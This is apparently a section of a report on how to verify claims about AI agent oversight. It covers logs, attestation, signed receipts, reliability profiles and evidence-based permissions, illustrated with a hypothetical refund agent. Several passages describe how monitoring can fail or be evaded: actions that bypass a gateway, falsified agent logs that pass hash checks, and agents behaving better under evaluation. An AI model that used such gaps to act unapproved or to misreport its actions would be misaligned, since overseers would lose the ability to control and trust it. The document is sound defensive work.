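The app studies faced the same problem when data did not appear in the traffic. Koch and colleagues planted 18 kinds of data and saw only five of them in the traffic. The other 13 may have stayed on the phone, or apps may have sent them in a disguised form or after the one-minute test ended. The researchers therefore treat their result as a lower bound on what apps send. An operator should be as careful with an empty log, and should plant some tests even in a month when nothing seems wrong.

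### Reading the code instead

Watching an agent takes time, and testing it can be risky if a planted refund is paid by mistake. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose assessing autonomy without running the agent, by scoring its orchestration code. This code connects the model to its tools and controls what happens next. Their taxonomy covers the agent's possible impact and how the agent is overseen. They demonstrate the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on selected applications.

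Inspecting code has an advantage over observing traffic because code includes actions the agent could take but has not yet taken. For example, the complaints agent may have a tool for changing customers' bank details that it did not use in October. The tool would not appear in October's traffic, but someone reading the code would find it and could also see whether the program asks for approval before calling it. Code can also be inspected before deployment, when there is no traffic.

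Code inspection is good evidence of what a system is able to do and, together with the settings, of the configured level. Determining the effective level requires observation or testing, because what happens in operation also depends on the settings, the rights of payment keys and other companies' servers.

In the app studies, checking code and running the apps gave different results, in both directions. Lalaine began with a quick search of app code for certain functions that read sensitive data. In a random sample of 400 apps where this search found none and the labels agreed with the privacy policies, 9.75% still had a mismatch when run. On the Vision Pro, Xiong and colleagues found that 54 of 374 app files declared a use for the headset's special sensors, but they saw no app send raw sensor readings. The apps may not send such readings, or 20 minutes of automatic use may not have triggered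 them to.

Reading code is also much faster than running it. The code search in Lalaine covered 366,685 apps in 20 hours, whereas running the apps on four phones allowed about 600 tests a day. Xiao and colleagues used the code search to choose what to test on the phones. An operator can similarly list every tool in the agent's code that can change something, compare that list with the tools in the gate's log, and aim its first planted tests at the tools missing from the log.

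### Products that compare declared with observed behaviour

Some companies now sell or plan to sell products that do part of this comparison. Daljeet (2026), in *Not Your Daddy's Firewall*, describes Maya, a product from the company he founded. The operator declares a few facts about each agent, such as which model providers it may use, which other agents it may contact and whether it may reach the public internet. Maya watches network connections and reports a "deviation" when an agent's behavior contradicts the declaration. The operator's own systems or Maya's default settings then determine whether the response is to raise an alarm, contain the agent or cut the connection.

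Daljeet is fairly open about the limits. Maya's declarations are "operator assertions, not attestations", so an operator who declares that an agent may contact anyone will see no deviations, although Maya is supposed to flag such broad declarations as a risk. Maya also acts only on traffic after the packet that triggered the alarm. This could still prevent most of the damage from a leak that continues for hours, but a single $400 refund may already have gone through, and the procedure above would count it as a failure.

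He says that Maya spots a deviation in milliseconds and that operators can contain it in seconds. These are a vendor's claims, without test results, and the vendor was still looking for early customers for the product in August 2026. The claims are about speed, but an operator needs to know what share of forbidden actions Maya detects and how often it raises false alarms.

Alibaba Cloud's *Agent firewall*, a documentation page from May 2026, describes a service that first identifies agents, and the MCP tools and models they use, from network traffic. It also records the agents' communication with those models and can restrict their outside connections with blocklists and other rules. Finding agents this way would help an operator that does not know how many it has, since a coverage figure means little if it leaves out whole agents. The page gives no detection rates. According to the page,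 customers must turn on protection for their agents, so an agent that has been identified is not necessarily protected.

Apple offers iPhone users a simpler version. *A Big Step Forward?* (2025) examines the App Privacy Report, which Apple introduced with iOS 15.2 to give users information about how their apps behave. An Apple director called it "a good complement" to the privacy labels. Users can look for contradictions by comparing the developer's declarations in the label with the phone's observations in the report.

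A product that both controls an agent and measures that control can help with the matching and the planted tests, but it cannot supply the independent count. If Maya or Alibaba's firewall misses a connection, its own coverage figure will probably omit it too. The operator of the complaints agent would still need the payment company's ledger for that count.

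## What can traffic not show, and can cryptographic proof supply it?

The payment company's ledger can show that a $400 refund went out without approval, but not why the agent proposed it or, had an employee approved it, whether she understood it. The operator can get some of this missing information by collecting records in a better place, but recording more traffic won't supply the rest.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, is the official US account of such difficulties. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It reports what practitioners find hard but doesn't measure how often monitoring fails. Practitioners agreed that someone has to monitor AI systems after release, but they had few validated methods for doing it.

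### Content, local actions and purpose

Encryption hides a message's contents from anyone watching the network. A monitor can record that the complaints agent sent two kilobytes to the e-mail provider at 10:02, but not that the agent promised a customer $400. An operator can read the message before its software encrypts it, but a company that uses another company's hosted agent usually can't. Reading every message also exposes customers' names, addresses and sometimes medical details. Rao and colleagues list privacy as a barrier to every kind of monitoring. If the operator strips personal details from its logs, it may also delete the evidence that one customer received another's address.

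Some actions never cross the network. If the agent overwrites a file of approved refunds on its own machine, the network monitor records nothing. The operating system's records could show the change if the operator keeps them. Rao and colleagues describe a related blind spot in companies whose staff use AI services through personal accounts and devices.

A call's purpose is harder to recover from traffic. The agent may look up a customer's past orders to settle a complaint or to answer a question it should have refused, and the two lookups can produce identical traffic. The model may state a purpose in its written reasoning, but that is the agent's own account. Rao and colleagues cite a similar limit in Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing how people use its models, which cannot definitively determine what a user intended.

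### Understanding and rare events

An approval log can record that an employee's account accepted a refund at 10:02:11. But even a complete set of records can't show what she understood, according to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. This may come to matter legally, because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of their own tendency to trust automation. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations is evidence of neither. Planted tests give better evidence, because a reviewer who rejects a wrong refund has probably noticed something, but they measure her decisions without showing her reasons.

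Rare events may be missing from the records, just as a month's log may contain no denials. If the agent confuses two customers with the same name in one complaint out of 50,000 and handles 2,000 complaints a month, it has a 62% chance of going a year without making that mistake. A planted test can show how the gate handles a refund based on that mistake, but not how often the agent will propose one. Repeating one complaint may not show how often either, since an agent can behave differently when given the same task twice.

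### Records written by the party being judged

A NIST workshop participant asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" Such monitoring is hardest to trust when the software under examination writes the only record.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. One of them, SWE-agent, lost information without anyone interfering. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the resulting records looked complete.

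A common remedy is a hash chain, in which each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming agent, and then made its software write false records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply in 14 and adding a made-up sentence in the other 14. All 28 chains passed verification, because a chain protects an entry only after the software has written it.

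Careful reading helped only somewhat in telling altered records from originals. The researchers made one change to a copy of each of 115 records and mixed the altered copies with the originals. The model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

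Checking the agent's record against a second one worked much better. The researchers' test environment kept its own ledger outside the agent's software. On a separate set of runs, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The runs were programming tasks and the researchers chose the alterations, so the rates may not carry over to refunds. But the operator of the complaints agent uses the same method when it compares the gate's log with the payment company's ledger.

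### A proof that the guardrail ran

A customer chatting with an agent online has neither of those records. She has to take the developer's word that a guardrail screened the answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use remote attestation to give her something she can check. Their system works in six steps:

1. The developer publishes a wrapper program, which contains the guardrail and its settings and handles everything that goes into and out of the agent.
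2. The developer starts the wrapper in an enclave, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from other software. The platform computes a hash of the loaded program, called the measurement, *m*.
3. The developer loads the private agent, including its system prompt, into the wrapper. This happens after the measurement, so the developer doesn't have to publish the agent.
4. A user sends a question, *x*. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains an answer, *r*.
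5. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r), and the platform signs a document that contains both *m* and *d*.
6. The user receives the answer and the signed document.

To check the document, the user first confirms that its signature leads back to the platform's published certificate. She then computes the expected measurement from the wrapper's public code and compares it with *m*, which would not match if the developer had used a different guardrail. Finally, she hashes her question and the answer and compares the result with *d*, which would not match if somebody had altered the answer afterwards. The project page for *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents* shows that the document also carries a timestamp.

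The prototype's chat version leaves the question out of the hash. Its proof therefore covers the answer "Yes, you qualify for a refund", but not which customer's question the agent answered. Anyone who relies on short answers would need the full version.

### What the prototype cost and how it performed

Jin and colleagues built the prototype with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, and Loki, which checks facts by searching the web.

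| Task | In the enclave | On an ordinary server | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 30% |
| Answering in the unsafe-content test | 2.83 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 seconds | 16.0 seconds | 28% |
| Answering in the fact-checking test | 2.41 seconds | 1.93 seconds | 25% |

Creating the signed document added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds. Times varied a lot between answers, so the percentages are approximate. The delay is tolerable for a chatbot, and the fact check takes far longer than the proof.

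The server cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month. A small server that could run the agent without an enclave cost $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month. The enclave requires a larger machine because it has to hold the guardrail's whole software environment in memory. The added cost would be lower for a company that already rents a larger machine.

The researchers also tested tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the answer in another 100. Verification caught every change. These tests show that the hashes and signatures work as designed. The tests did not include attacks on the enclave or attempts to bypass the guardrail.

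### What the proof leaves open

A valid proof establishes that this version of the wrapper, with this guardrail in it, ran and produced this answer, but not that the guardrail judged the answer correctly. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in the test, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of the false claims but also rejected 39% of the true ones. An unsafe answer that the guardrail misses still gets a valid proof. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also look for answers that it wrongly accepts. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise the system as proof of safety.

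Another gap in the prototype, which a buyer could easily overlook, is that Llama Guard 3 did not run inside the enclave. The wrapper sent the text to an outside service and acted on the reply. The measurement covers the code that made this request, but the user has to trust that the service ran the right model. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a separate method, SVIP, for proving that a specific model produced a specific output.

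The proof also covers only what passes through the wrapper. A developer could run a second copy of the agent without a guardrail, and the proofs from the first copy would remain valid. Even inside the enclave, the guarantee holds only if the wrapper gives the private agent no way around the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only prompt text from the developer, not code.

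Suppose the operator of the complaints agent ran its approval gate in an enclave and published the gate's code and rules. The payment company could then verify that the gate still had the $50 limit, because a quiet change to $5,000 would produce a different measurement. But if the payment company renamed its refund function, the gate's rule would no longer recognise a refund, and the proof would not reveal this because the measurement would still match the published gate.

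### Who vouches for the hardware

Remote attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in whoever makes or runs the hardware. In the prototype, Amazon fills this role by measuring the wrapper and protecting the signing keys. Jin and colleagues argue that no new party has to be trusted because the developer already depends on Amazon's servers. But the user may be trusting Amazon for the first time. Attestation can also fail technically. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a past processor flaw that attackers could use to forge attestations.

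*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) combines attestation with a signed record of each action and who authorised it. The machine reports its measurements, a separate verifier compares them with known good values, and a third party, such as an auditor, uses the verdict. For example, suppose an operator has promised that an audited model handles refunds. If the action record looks in order but the hardware reports a different model, Sokolov labels the case "Contested".

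In a small trial, the verifier accepted a good measurement, contested a changed one and rejected a replayed old one. It also rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine measurement. Sokolov simulated the security chip in software and used a stand-in for the model's hash, so the trial shows that the protocol works but not how it would perform on real hardware.

A newer proposal, AEGIS, attests behaviour as well as code. According to *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), it checks whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job on a shared computing cluster. This comes closer to answering the operator's question about refunds, but AEGIS, too, can check only the actions it observes.

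### Signed receipts for actions

A signed receipt records what a control decided about one action. *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026) describes a detailed version. At the start of a session, the agent gets a signed list of what it may do. It must present this list with every request to a gateway that runs as a separate process. The gateway checks the signature, the expiry date, the policy version and whether the list includes the requested action. It then signs a receipt and either forwards the request or refuses it.

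The receipt records the time of the decision, the tool, the outcome and a hash of the policy in force. It contains a hash of the request's details but not the details themselves. An auditor who has the original request for a $400 refund can confirm that the gateway approved exactly that request, but she can't learn the amount from the receipt alone.

The gateway must store a receipt before it forwards a permitted request, so that a crash partway through cannot leave a permitted action unrecorded. The receipt therefore proves only that the gateway permitted the refund, which may still fail at the payment company.

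How much the receipts cover depends on where the gateway sits:

| Position of the gateway | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| In front of particular tool servers | Calls to those servers | Shell commands and direct calls to other services |
| Between all services on an internal network | Calls from one service to another | Work inside a single program |
| At the network's exit | All outgoing calls | Actions that stay on the machine |
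| In front of one critical system, such as payments | Agent requests to that system | Every other system |

Michalak lists uncovered routes as a threat and includes an optional field for the gateway's position. With this field, a reader can at least see which routes the receipts were supposed to cover.

AgentROA is one person's proposal, not a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) lists Michalak's draft as expired and archived in October 2026, and none of the IETF's publication streams had adopted it. A vendor that claims to follow AgentROA is citing a design that the IETF has not endorsed.

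### The action that leaves no receipt

Two different versions of October could leave identical records at the gateway. In the first, the complaints agent pays two large refunds, both with approval, and the gateway signs a receipt for each. In the second, the agent also pays a third large refund without approval, by a route that bypasses the gateway and produces no receipt. Anyone who reads only the gateway's records must reach the same verdict on both versions, although the statement "a person approved every large refund" is true only in the first.

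Zhao proves this in general. If an unapproved action could have occurred without changing the records, no rule can reliably establish from those records that every action was approved. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the records pass every check whether or not the action occurred. Numbering the receipts would reveal a deleted receipt, but not the third refund, which never had a number.

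Michalak's design addresses this problem for a single system. The payment company can refuse any agent request without a valid receipt, a rule called "no receipt, no action" in the draft. If the company applies the rule to every refund, no refund can happen there without a receipt. This is complete mediation at the destination. The guarantee comes from the refusal, and the signature only helps the company decide what to refuse. The operator would still have to test that the company refuses these requests.

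AgentROA's gateway also belongs to the operator, who may be the party under suspicion. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives the agent's call, rather than the operator's gateway, signs a receipt of what it observed. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then adds it to a public log that nobody can edit without detection. Outsiders can see which service signed and a reference to the agent's permission, but not the refund. Even an operator with complete control of the agent couldn't forge such a receipt without the service's key.

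Receipts take little computing time. On a laptop with a simulated log, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28. The main obstacle is adoption, because every service has to choose to issue receipts and, according to Figuera, none does yet. A log could also return an incomplete set of receipts, such as 10 genuine ones when it holds 20. An empty log could mean that the agent did nothing or that it acted only on services that don't issue receipts.

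### Which evidence answers which question

For the complaints agent, the available evidence divides up as follows.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Did the agent's machine contact this service, and when? | What did the encrypted message say? |
| Operating-system records | Which files and programs did the agent touch on this machine? | What happened on other companies' systems? |
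| The payment company's ledger | Which refunds took effect, and for how much? | Did anyone approve them? |
| An approval log that the agent cannot write to | Did this employee's account approve this refund in advance? | Did she understand it? |
| Planted tests | Does the gate or the reviewer stop this kind of refund? | How often does the agent propose one? |
| Remote attestation | Which program handled this answer? | Did it judge correctly, and was there another route? |
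| The gateway's signed receipt | What did the gateway decide, and under which policy? | Did the refund go through, and did others avoid the gateway? |
| The receiving service's signed receipt | What did that service see the agent do? | What did the agent do at services that issue no receipts? |

Attestation and receipts are most useful to outsiders, such as a customer or an insurer, who cannot see the ledger and the approval log or have no reason to trust the operator's copies. None of the eight gives direct evidence of why the agent made a call. An operator's policy that depends on purpose, for example one that allows order lookups only to settle a complaint, therefore needs a rule that software can check, such as requiring an open complaint from the same customer.

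## How should a protection claim be stated so that evidence can refute it?

A protection claim should state which actions are prevented, in which deployment, under what conditions and over what period, so that evidence can refute it. For example, suppose the claim is that the complaints agent paid no refund above $50 without approval in October. One unapproved $400 refund by the agent in the payment company's October ledger would refute it. The same refund could not refute a claim that the agent is "level 3" or "enterprise-grade", because neither label rules out any particular event.

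Hsu and colleagues propose a detailed format for protection claims, the Agent Reliability Profile, in a September 2026 working draft circulated for comment. They wrote it for financial firms, partly because the US banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk. Banks therefore have no common way to describe their agents to an examiner. They think the format could work in other industries if experts there defined their own operating domains.

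### The claim and what would refute it

For a deployment D, the scope of the claim is

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier. O is the operational design domain, meaning the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and C is the control envelope, meaning all the controls around the agent. The company claims that the agent works reliably within these limits and claims nothing about what happens outside them.

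The issued Profile adds what a reader needs to check that claim:

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E is the evidence, with a source for each entry. F is a set of pass-or-fail conditions called floors. V is how long the Profile is valid and what would end it early. I is the identity of the deployment, issuer and method, with signatures.

D is much narrower than a product. It includes the model version, the program around the model, the list of tools, the credentials, the hosting environment, the accountable owner and the time when this configuration was in force. Two companies that buy the same agent but give it different payment keys therefore need two Profiles.

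For each part of the scope, Hsu and colleagues name an observation that would refute it. The last four rows of the table extend this idea to the rest of the Profile.

| Part | Entry for the complaints agent | Observation against it |
|---|---|---|
| T | An employee reviews every refund above $50 | The approval log shows that she accepts them by reflex |
| O | Complaints from domestic customers | The agent carries on with a complaint from abroad |
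| A⁺, A⁻ | May pay refunds; may not change bank details | The payment key allows changes to bank details |
| C | An approval gate in enforce mode | The documents list the gate, but the running system lacks it |
| E | The gate denied 196 of 200 planted writes | The stored test record shows a different result |
| F | No unapproved refund above $50 during testing | One such refund |
| V | One month, or until the model changes | The month is over, or the model has changed |
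| I | Signed for this configuration | The running configuration is a different one |

The payment key refutes the action claim even if the agent has never used the key's extra rights, so somebody has to inspect the key as well as the traffic.

The draft sorts actions into 12 classes, roughly by how hard they are to undo. They run from reading data (A1) through sending messages to outsiders (A7) and moving funds (A9) to creating other agents or giving them credentials (A12). The classes are coarse enough that a $5 refund and a $5,000 refund are both A9, so a limit on the amount belongs in the control envelope. Several agents can also do together what none of them is allowed to do alone. For example, one might look up an account, another prepare a payment and a third submit it. A Profile for such a group has to cover the combined action.

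The operating domain matters because an agent's record on one kind of work may not carry over to another. Princeton researchers report that an agent that is reliable at open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service. An agent should also notice when it has left its domain, and then stop, refuse or ask for help. In the draft's example, a market research agent should refuse instructions about margin calls.

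The draft lists 55 controls that a company might use for the control envelope, but it doesn't prescribe any of them. A Profile records the controls the company chose and tests whether they exist. An accurate Profile can therefore describe a badly protected agent, so the reader still has to decide whether the controls are adequate.

### The five tiers

Each tier is defined by what the agent does and who takes over when it can't continue. Hsu and colleagues give the observation that would refute a T2 claim, and the observations that would refute claims for the other tiers follow from those tiers' definitions.

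| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | What would refute the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests; a person does the task | Nobody needs to | The agent changes something itself |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person | One request sets off a chain of actions |
| T2 | Carries out a task in several steps; a person approves every material action | The person, who is involved throughout | Reviewers accept proposals by reflex |
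| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or at a defined hazard | A person, after a handoff | The agent passes a hazard without asking, or nobody competent responds in time |
| T4 | Acts within limits without approval at the time; software blocks everything else | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | An action outside the limits takes effect, or the safe state fails |

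At T3, the risk lies mainly in the handoff, so the draft proposes measuring the handoff directly. Testers would record whether the agent asks at the right moment, how long a person takes to respond and then to gain real control, what information that person receives, and what the agent does while it waits.

### Floors and the source of each entry

A company sets the floors before testing. If the agent fails any of them, the company can't issue the Profile, however good the average results are. For a coding agent, the draft's floors include never attempting a catastrophic action and being able to recover from every tool failure.

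One clean run is weak evidence for such a floor because an agent can respond differently to the same task. The draft's reliability measures come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Narayanan, 2026), which covers consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. In tests of 15 models, recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Current models are newer than those tested, so the gap may have changed. Princeton reports fewer violations by recent models, but incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violations.

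The provenance map gives the source of each material entry in the Profile.

| Source | Meaning | Level it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | A test or observation produced the entry | Effective |
| Configuration-derived | Someone checked it against the settings of the deployed system | Configured |
| Document-derived | It comes from a signed policy or design document | Declared |
| Owner-attested | A named person vouches for it | Declared |
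| Absent | Nobody has supplied evidence | None |

The map works entry by entry, so a reader can see that a company has tested its approval gate but has only the owner's statement about which customers the agent serves. If two sources disagree, the Profile has to show the conflict.

### Changes that void a Profile

Each Profile carries a machine-readable list of changes that would invalidate it. According to the draft, these would ordinarily include:

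- a new operating domain;
- a more consequential class of action;
- the removal of a critical control;
- new access rights;
- new routes by which agents delegate work to each other;
- a change to the model, or to the program around it, that could alter tested behaviour.

Some changes need only a partial retest, and cosmetic ones need none. The draft does not specify which changes belong in which group. Both of its worked examples also expire after a month even if nothing changes.

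When the payment company renamed its refund function, the complaints agent's tool list changed. The tool list is part of the deployment's identity, so the rename should at least have triggered a retest, provided someone compared the old list with the new one. If the company had instead changed what "check refund" does without changing its name or description, the comparison would have found no difference, and the operator would have had to rely on repeated planted tests or the monthly expiry.

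### Three levels of assurance and a separate flag

The format stays the same at every level, but the evidence and its independence change.

| Level | Who does what | What the company may claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Asserted | The company compiles the Profile from its documents and settings and runs no tests | "This is what we believe we have deployed" |
| 2: Validated | The company tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the tested conditions |
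| 3: Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs and signs the tests in the company's environment | The same, but with someone else doing the testing |

A company can reach different levels for the tier, domain, actions and controls. The headline level is the lowest of the four:

L = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

If an assessor has verified the actions and controls, only the company has tested the tier, and nobody has tested the domain, the headline is Level 1, the lowest of the four levels. Averaging them would give 2.25 and hide the fact that the domain is untested.

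Hsu and colleagues record benchmarking separately from the three assurance levels, as a flag that doesn't raise the level. In benchmarking, an independent assessor runs the agent in a shared reference environment, with hidden scenarios that change over time, so that companies can compare results. The flag doesn't raise the level because that environment has its own tools, data and credentials. An agent could do very well there while its real payment key has rights that nobody intended.

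Comparable results require more than a shared benchmark name. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored how fully benchmark papers describe their tests. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, while four on older, non-agent benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight fully specified its test environment. Ghaderi scored all the papers alone and in one pass, so the exact averages are uncertain. Hsu and colleagues propose a reference environment with a version number, fixed tools and a fixed scoring method.

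An earlier proposal, the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder from MLCommons (2025), rates how reliably a product performs a particular task. A product moves up the ladder as it meets reliability thresholds for a series of principles, such as staying within set boundaries. Hsu and colleagues would accept such a rating as evidence in a Profile, but not as a substitute for one.

### A read-only agent whose key can write

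The company behind the complaints agent also has a second agent, which looks up orders and drafts replies for employees to send. Company policy allows it only to read order data, but an administrator gave it a copy of an older key that can also edit orders. A short Level 1 Profile might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Order-lookup agent, with its model version, tool list and key as of 1 December | Configuration |
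| Tier | T0: reads and drafts; an employee sends the reply | Owner |
| Domain | Questions about domestic orders | Document |
| Permitted | A1 to A4: read, analyse, draft, recommend | Document |
| Prohibited | A5 to A12, including any change to an order | Document |
| Controls | Read-only access to orders | Document; **conflict: the key can edit orders** |
| | Log of every tool call | Configuration |
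| Floor | No order changes during testing | Absent: not tested |
| Validity | One month, or any change to the model, tools, key or controls | Document |
| Issuer | Head of customer service | Signature |

At Level 1, the company finds the conflict by comparing the policy with the key's permissions. The owner can replace the key, or accept the conflict and sign the Profile with the conflict shown. Accepting it is odd because the read-only claim has already failed the draft's own test, under which an action claim fails if the agent's permissions go beyond A⁺. A sensible rule would let the owner accept the risk but require them to drop the read-only claim.

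At Level 2, the company tests what the agent's key can do by creating a dummy order and trying to change it with the key. Asking the agent to make the change would not be enough, because if the model refused, the tester would not learn whether the order system would have accepted the edit.

If the order changes, the agent has no effective read-only boundary and fails the floor. If something blocks the edit, the tester has to find out what blocked it. The draft's testing software includes a component that limits the actions available during a test, and a block by that component is not evidence of protection in normal operation. If a gateway in the real deployment blocked the edit, the boundary held under the tested conditions, but it depends on the gateway, not the key. The company should then list the gateway in the control envelope and state that removing it voids the Profile. A read-only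 key would be simpler and would also cover routes that bypass the gateway.

### Permission that follows the evidence

When a listed change voids a Profile, someone has to decide what the agent may do in the meantime. The method in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* adjusts the agent's permissions automatically.

It counts a piece of evidence e at time t only if

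Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A test result can be genuine and recent but come from conditions that no longer hold. The evidence that passes both checks supports certain claims about the agent, and a policy turns those claims into permissions. The permissions can never exceed a ceiling that the agent's owner has set.

The paper demonstrates the method on a trading agent with a simulated broker. The owner's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself under market conditions covered by its evaluation. The test then switched the market to conditions the evaluation had not covered, while keeping the model, prompt, tools and keys the same. The agent could no longer place live orders and could only propose simulated orders of up to $1,000 for human approval. It regained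 its earlier permissions when the old conditions returned.

In another test, a gateway rejected an order that had been approved before permissions were reduced, while changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. A third test gave the same evidence to a more risk-tolerant policy, which still allowed live trading with a $5,000 limit. The permission therefore depends on both the evidence and the policy, and anyone checking it needs both.

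These were scripted tests of one author's software in one field. They show an agent losing and regaining permissions, but not earning more than it started with. The method also can't respond to a change that nobody has observed. If an agent can distinguish an evaluation from real use, it may behave better in the evaluation, so valid and applicable evidence could still be misleading. The paper acknowledges this problem but doesn't solve it.

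A simpler approach is to relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates good performance. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) turns this into a rule for each of an agent's skills, based on the share of outputs that a person had to correct. A skill can move up a tier of autonomy only if this correction rate is below a fixed threshold and lower than it was three review periods earlier. The skill must also pass a quality score, if a validated one exists, and a person must authorise the promotion on the record. Demotion is automatic if corrections become too frequent or the agent encounters cases that are too unfamiliar.

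This rule can promote an agent because its reviewer is tired and catches fewer errors. Suppose the complaints agent gets 10% of its refunds wrong throughout the autumn. The employee at first catches 90% of the errors, which gives a correction rate of 9%. By December she catches 10%, and the rate is 1%. With a threshold of 2%, the agent meets both conditions on corrections without having improved. Planted tests would expose the problem by measuring her catch rate. Dividing the 1% correction rate by her 10% catch rate gives the true error rate of 10%. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness and recommend periodic planted tests. Their pilot used another model to score the quality of answers to 40 to 60 prompts per condition and did not test the promotion rule.

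The two approaches detect different problems. If the company starts selling abroad, the authorisation method can restrict the complaints agent at the first foreign order, provided someone has recorded that the evidence covers only domestic orders. A correction rate would rise only after the agent had made mistakes and a reviewer had caught them, but it could reveal a problem that nobody had thought to list as a dependency.

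They also differ on increases. Weber and Taneja require a human decision for each promotion, whereas the authorisation method can raise permissions automatically, up to the owner's ceiling, if the policy allows it. An operator could combine them by letting software reduce permissions at once and requiring a person to approve any increase. A misleading run of good results could not then give the agent more permissions by itself, although a false alarm would cause some delay.

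### Would graded assurance work in practice?

Most Profiles would probably stay self-reported. Hsu and colleagues consider Levels 1 and 2 most useful for lower-risk agents and company-wide inventories, and Level 3 costs more. A Level 1 Profile is still useful because compiling it can reveal a key that contradicts the policy, and its specific entries give a customer or an examiner something to challenge. But a vendor might advertise "an Agent Reliability Profile" without mentioning the level, much as vendors reduce a SOC 2 report to a badge, so buyers should treat a Profile without a stated level as Level 1.

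A familiar problem with Level 3 is that the company being assessed usually pays the assessor. If the allegations against Delve and its auditors are true, an outside signature can mean very little. The draft leaves the rules on assessors' qualifications and conflicts of interest to a later phase. Its standard tests and hashed records would make it harder for an assessor to invent results, and a second assessor could repeat the work. The draft also mentions that a registry could select Profiles at random for retesting. A precise claim reduces the dependence on assessors too, since the payment company could use its own ledger to refute the claim about large refunds.

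Companies can also game the indicators. An operator could add a ten-second delay to the "approve" button, and the log would show longer reviews even if nobody read more. The operator could also plant only obvious errors, or define the domain so narrowly that the agent rarely meets a hard case. The Profile has to list what is out of scope, so a reader can at least notice a very narrow domain. Hsu and colleagues would also treat claims without evidence as unprofiled. They don't know whether these measures are enough and want pilots to test them.

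The speed at which agents change may be the hardest problem. If an agent changes every three days in ways that void its Profile, and a full retest takes two days, the Profile is valid only a third of the time. Large firms have a bigger task. According to the draft, 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents, and the payments company Stripe's platform has more than a thousand skills and tools.

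For such platforms, Hsu and colleagues propose a Platform Baseline Profile, which sets limits for every agent on the platform. It might state that no agent can move funds without approval, and a single counterexample would refute it. An independent assessor could verify the platform once, while Profiles for the individual agents remained at Level 1. This would greatly reduce testing, but one faulty platform control would undermine every Profile that relies on it. The Baseline Profile covers only containment, so the company would still have to test whether each agent does its job properly.

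No pilots or results appear to be public yet. Hsu and colleagues plan to start by checking whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. Companies would then compile Level 1 Profiles for real agents and test those agents at Level 2. Hsu and colleagues would count Level 2 as a success if the tests revealed something that surprised the companies, such as documented controls that nobody had configured. They would stop after Level 1 if the Profiles cost too much to produce or didn't help anyone make a decision.
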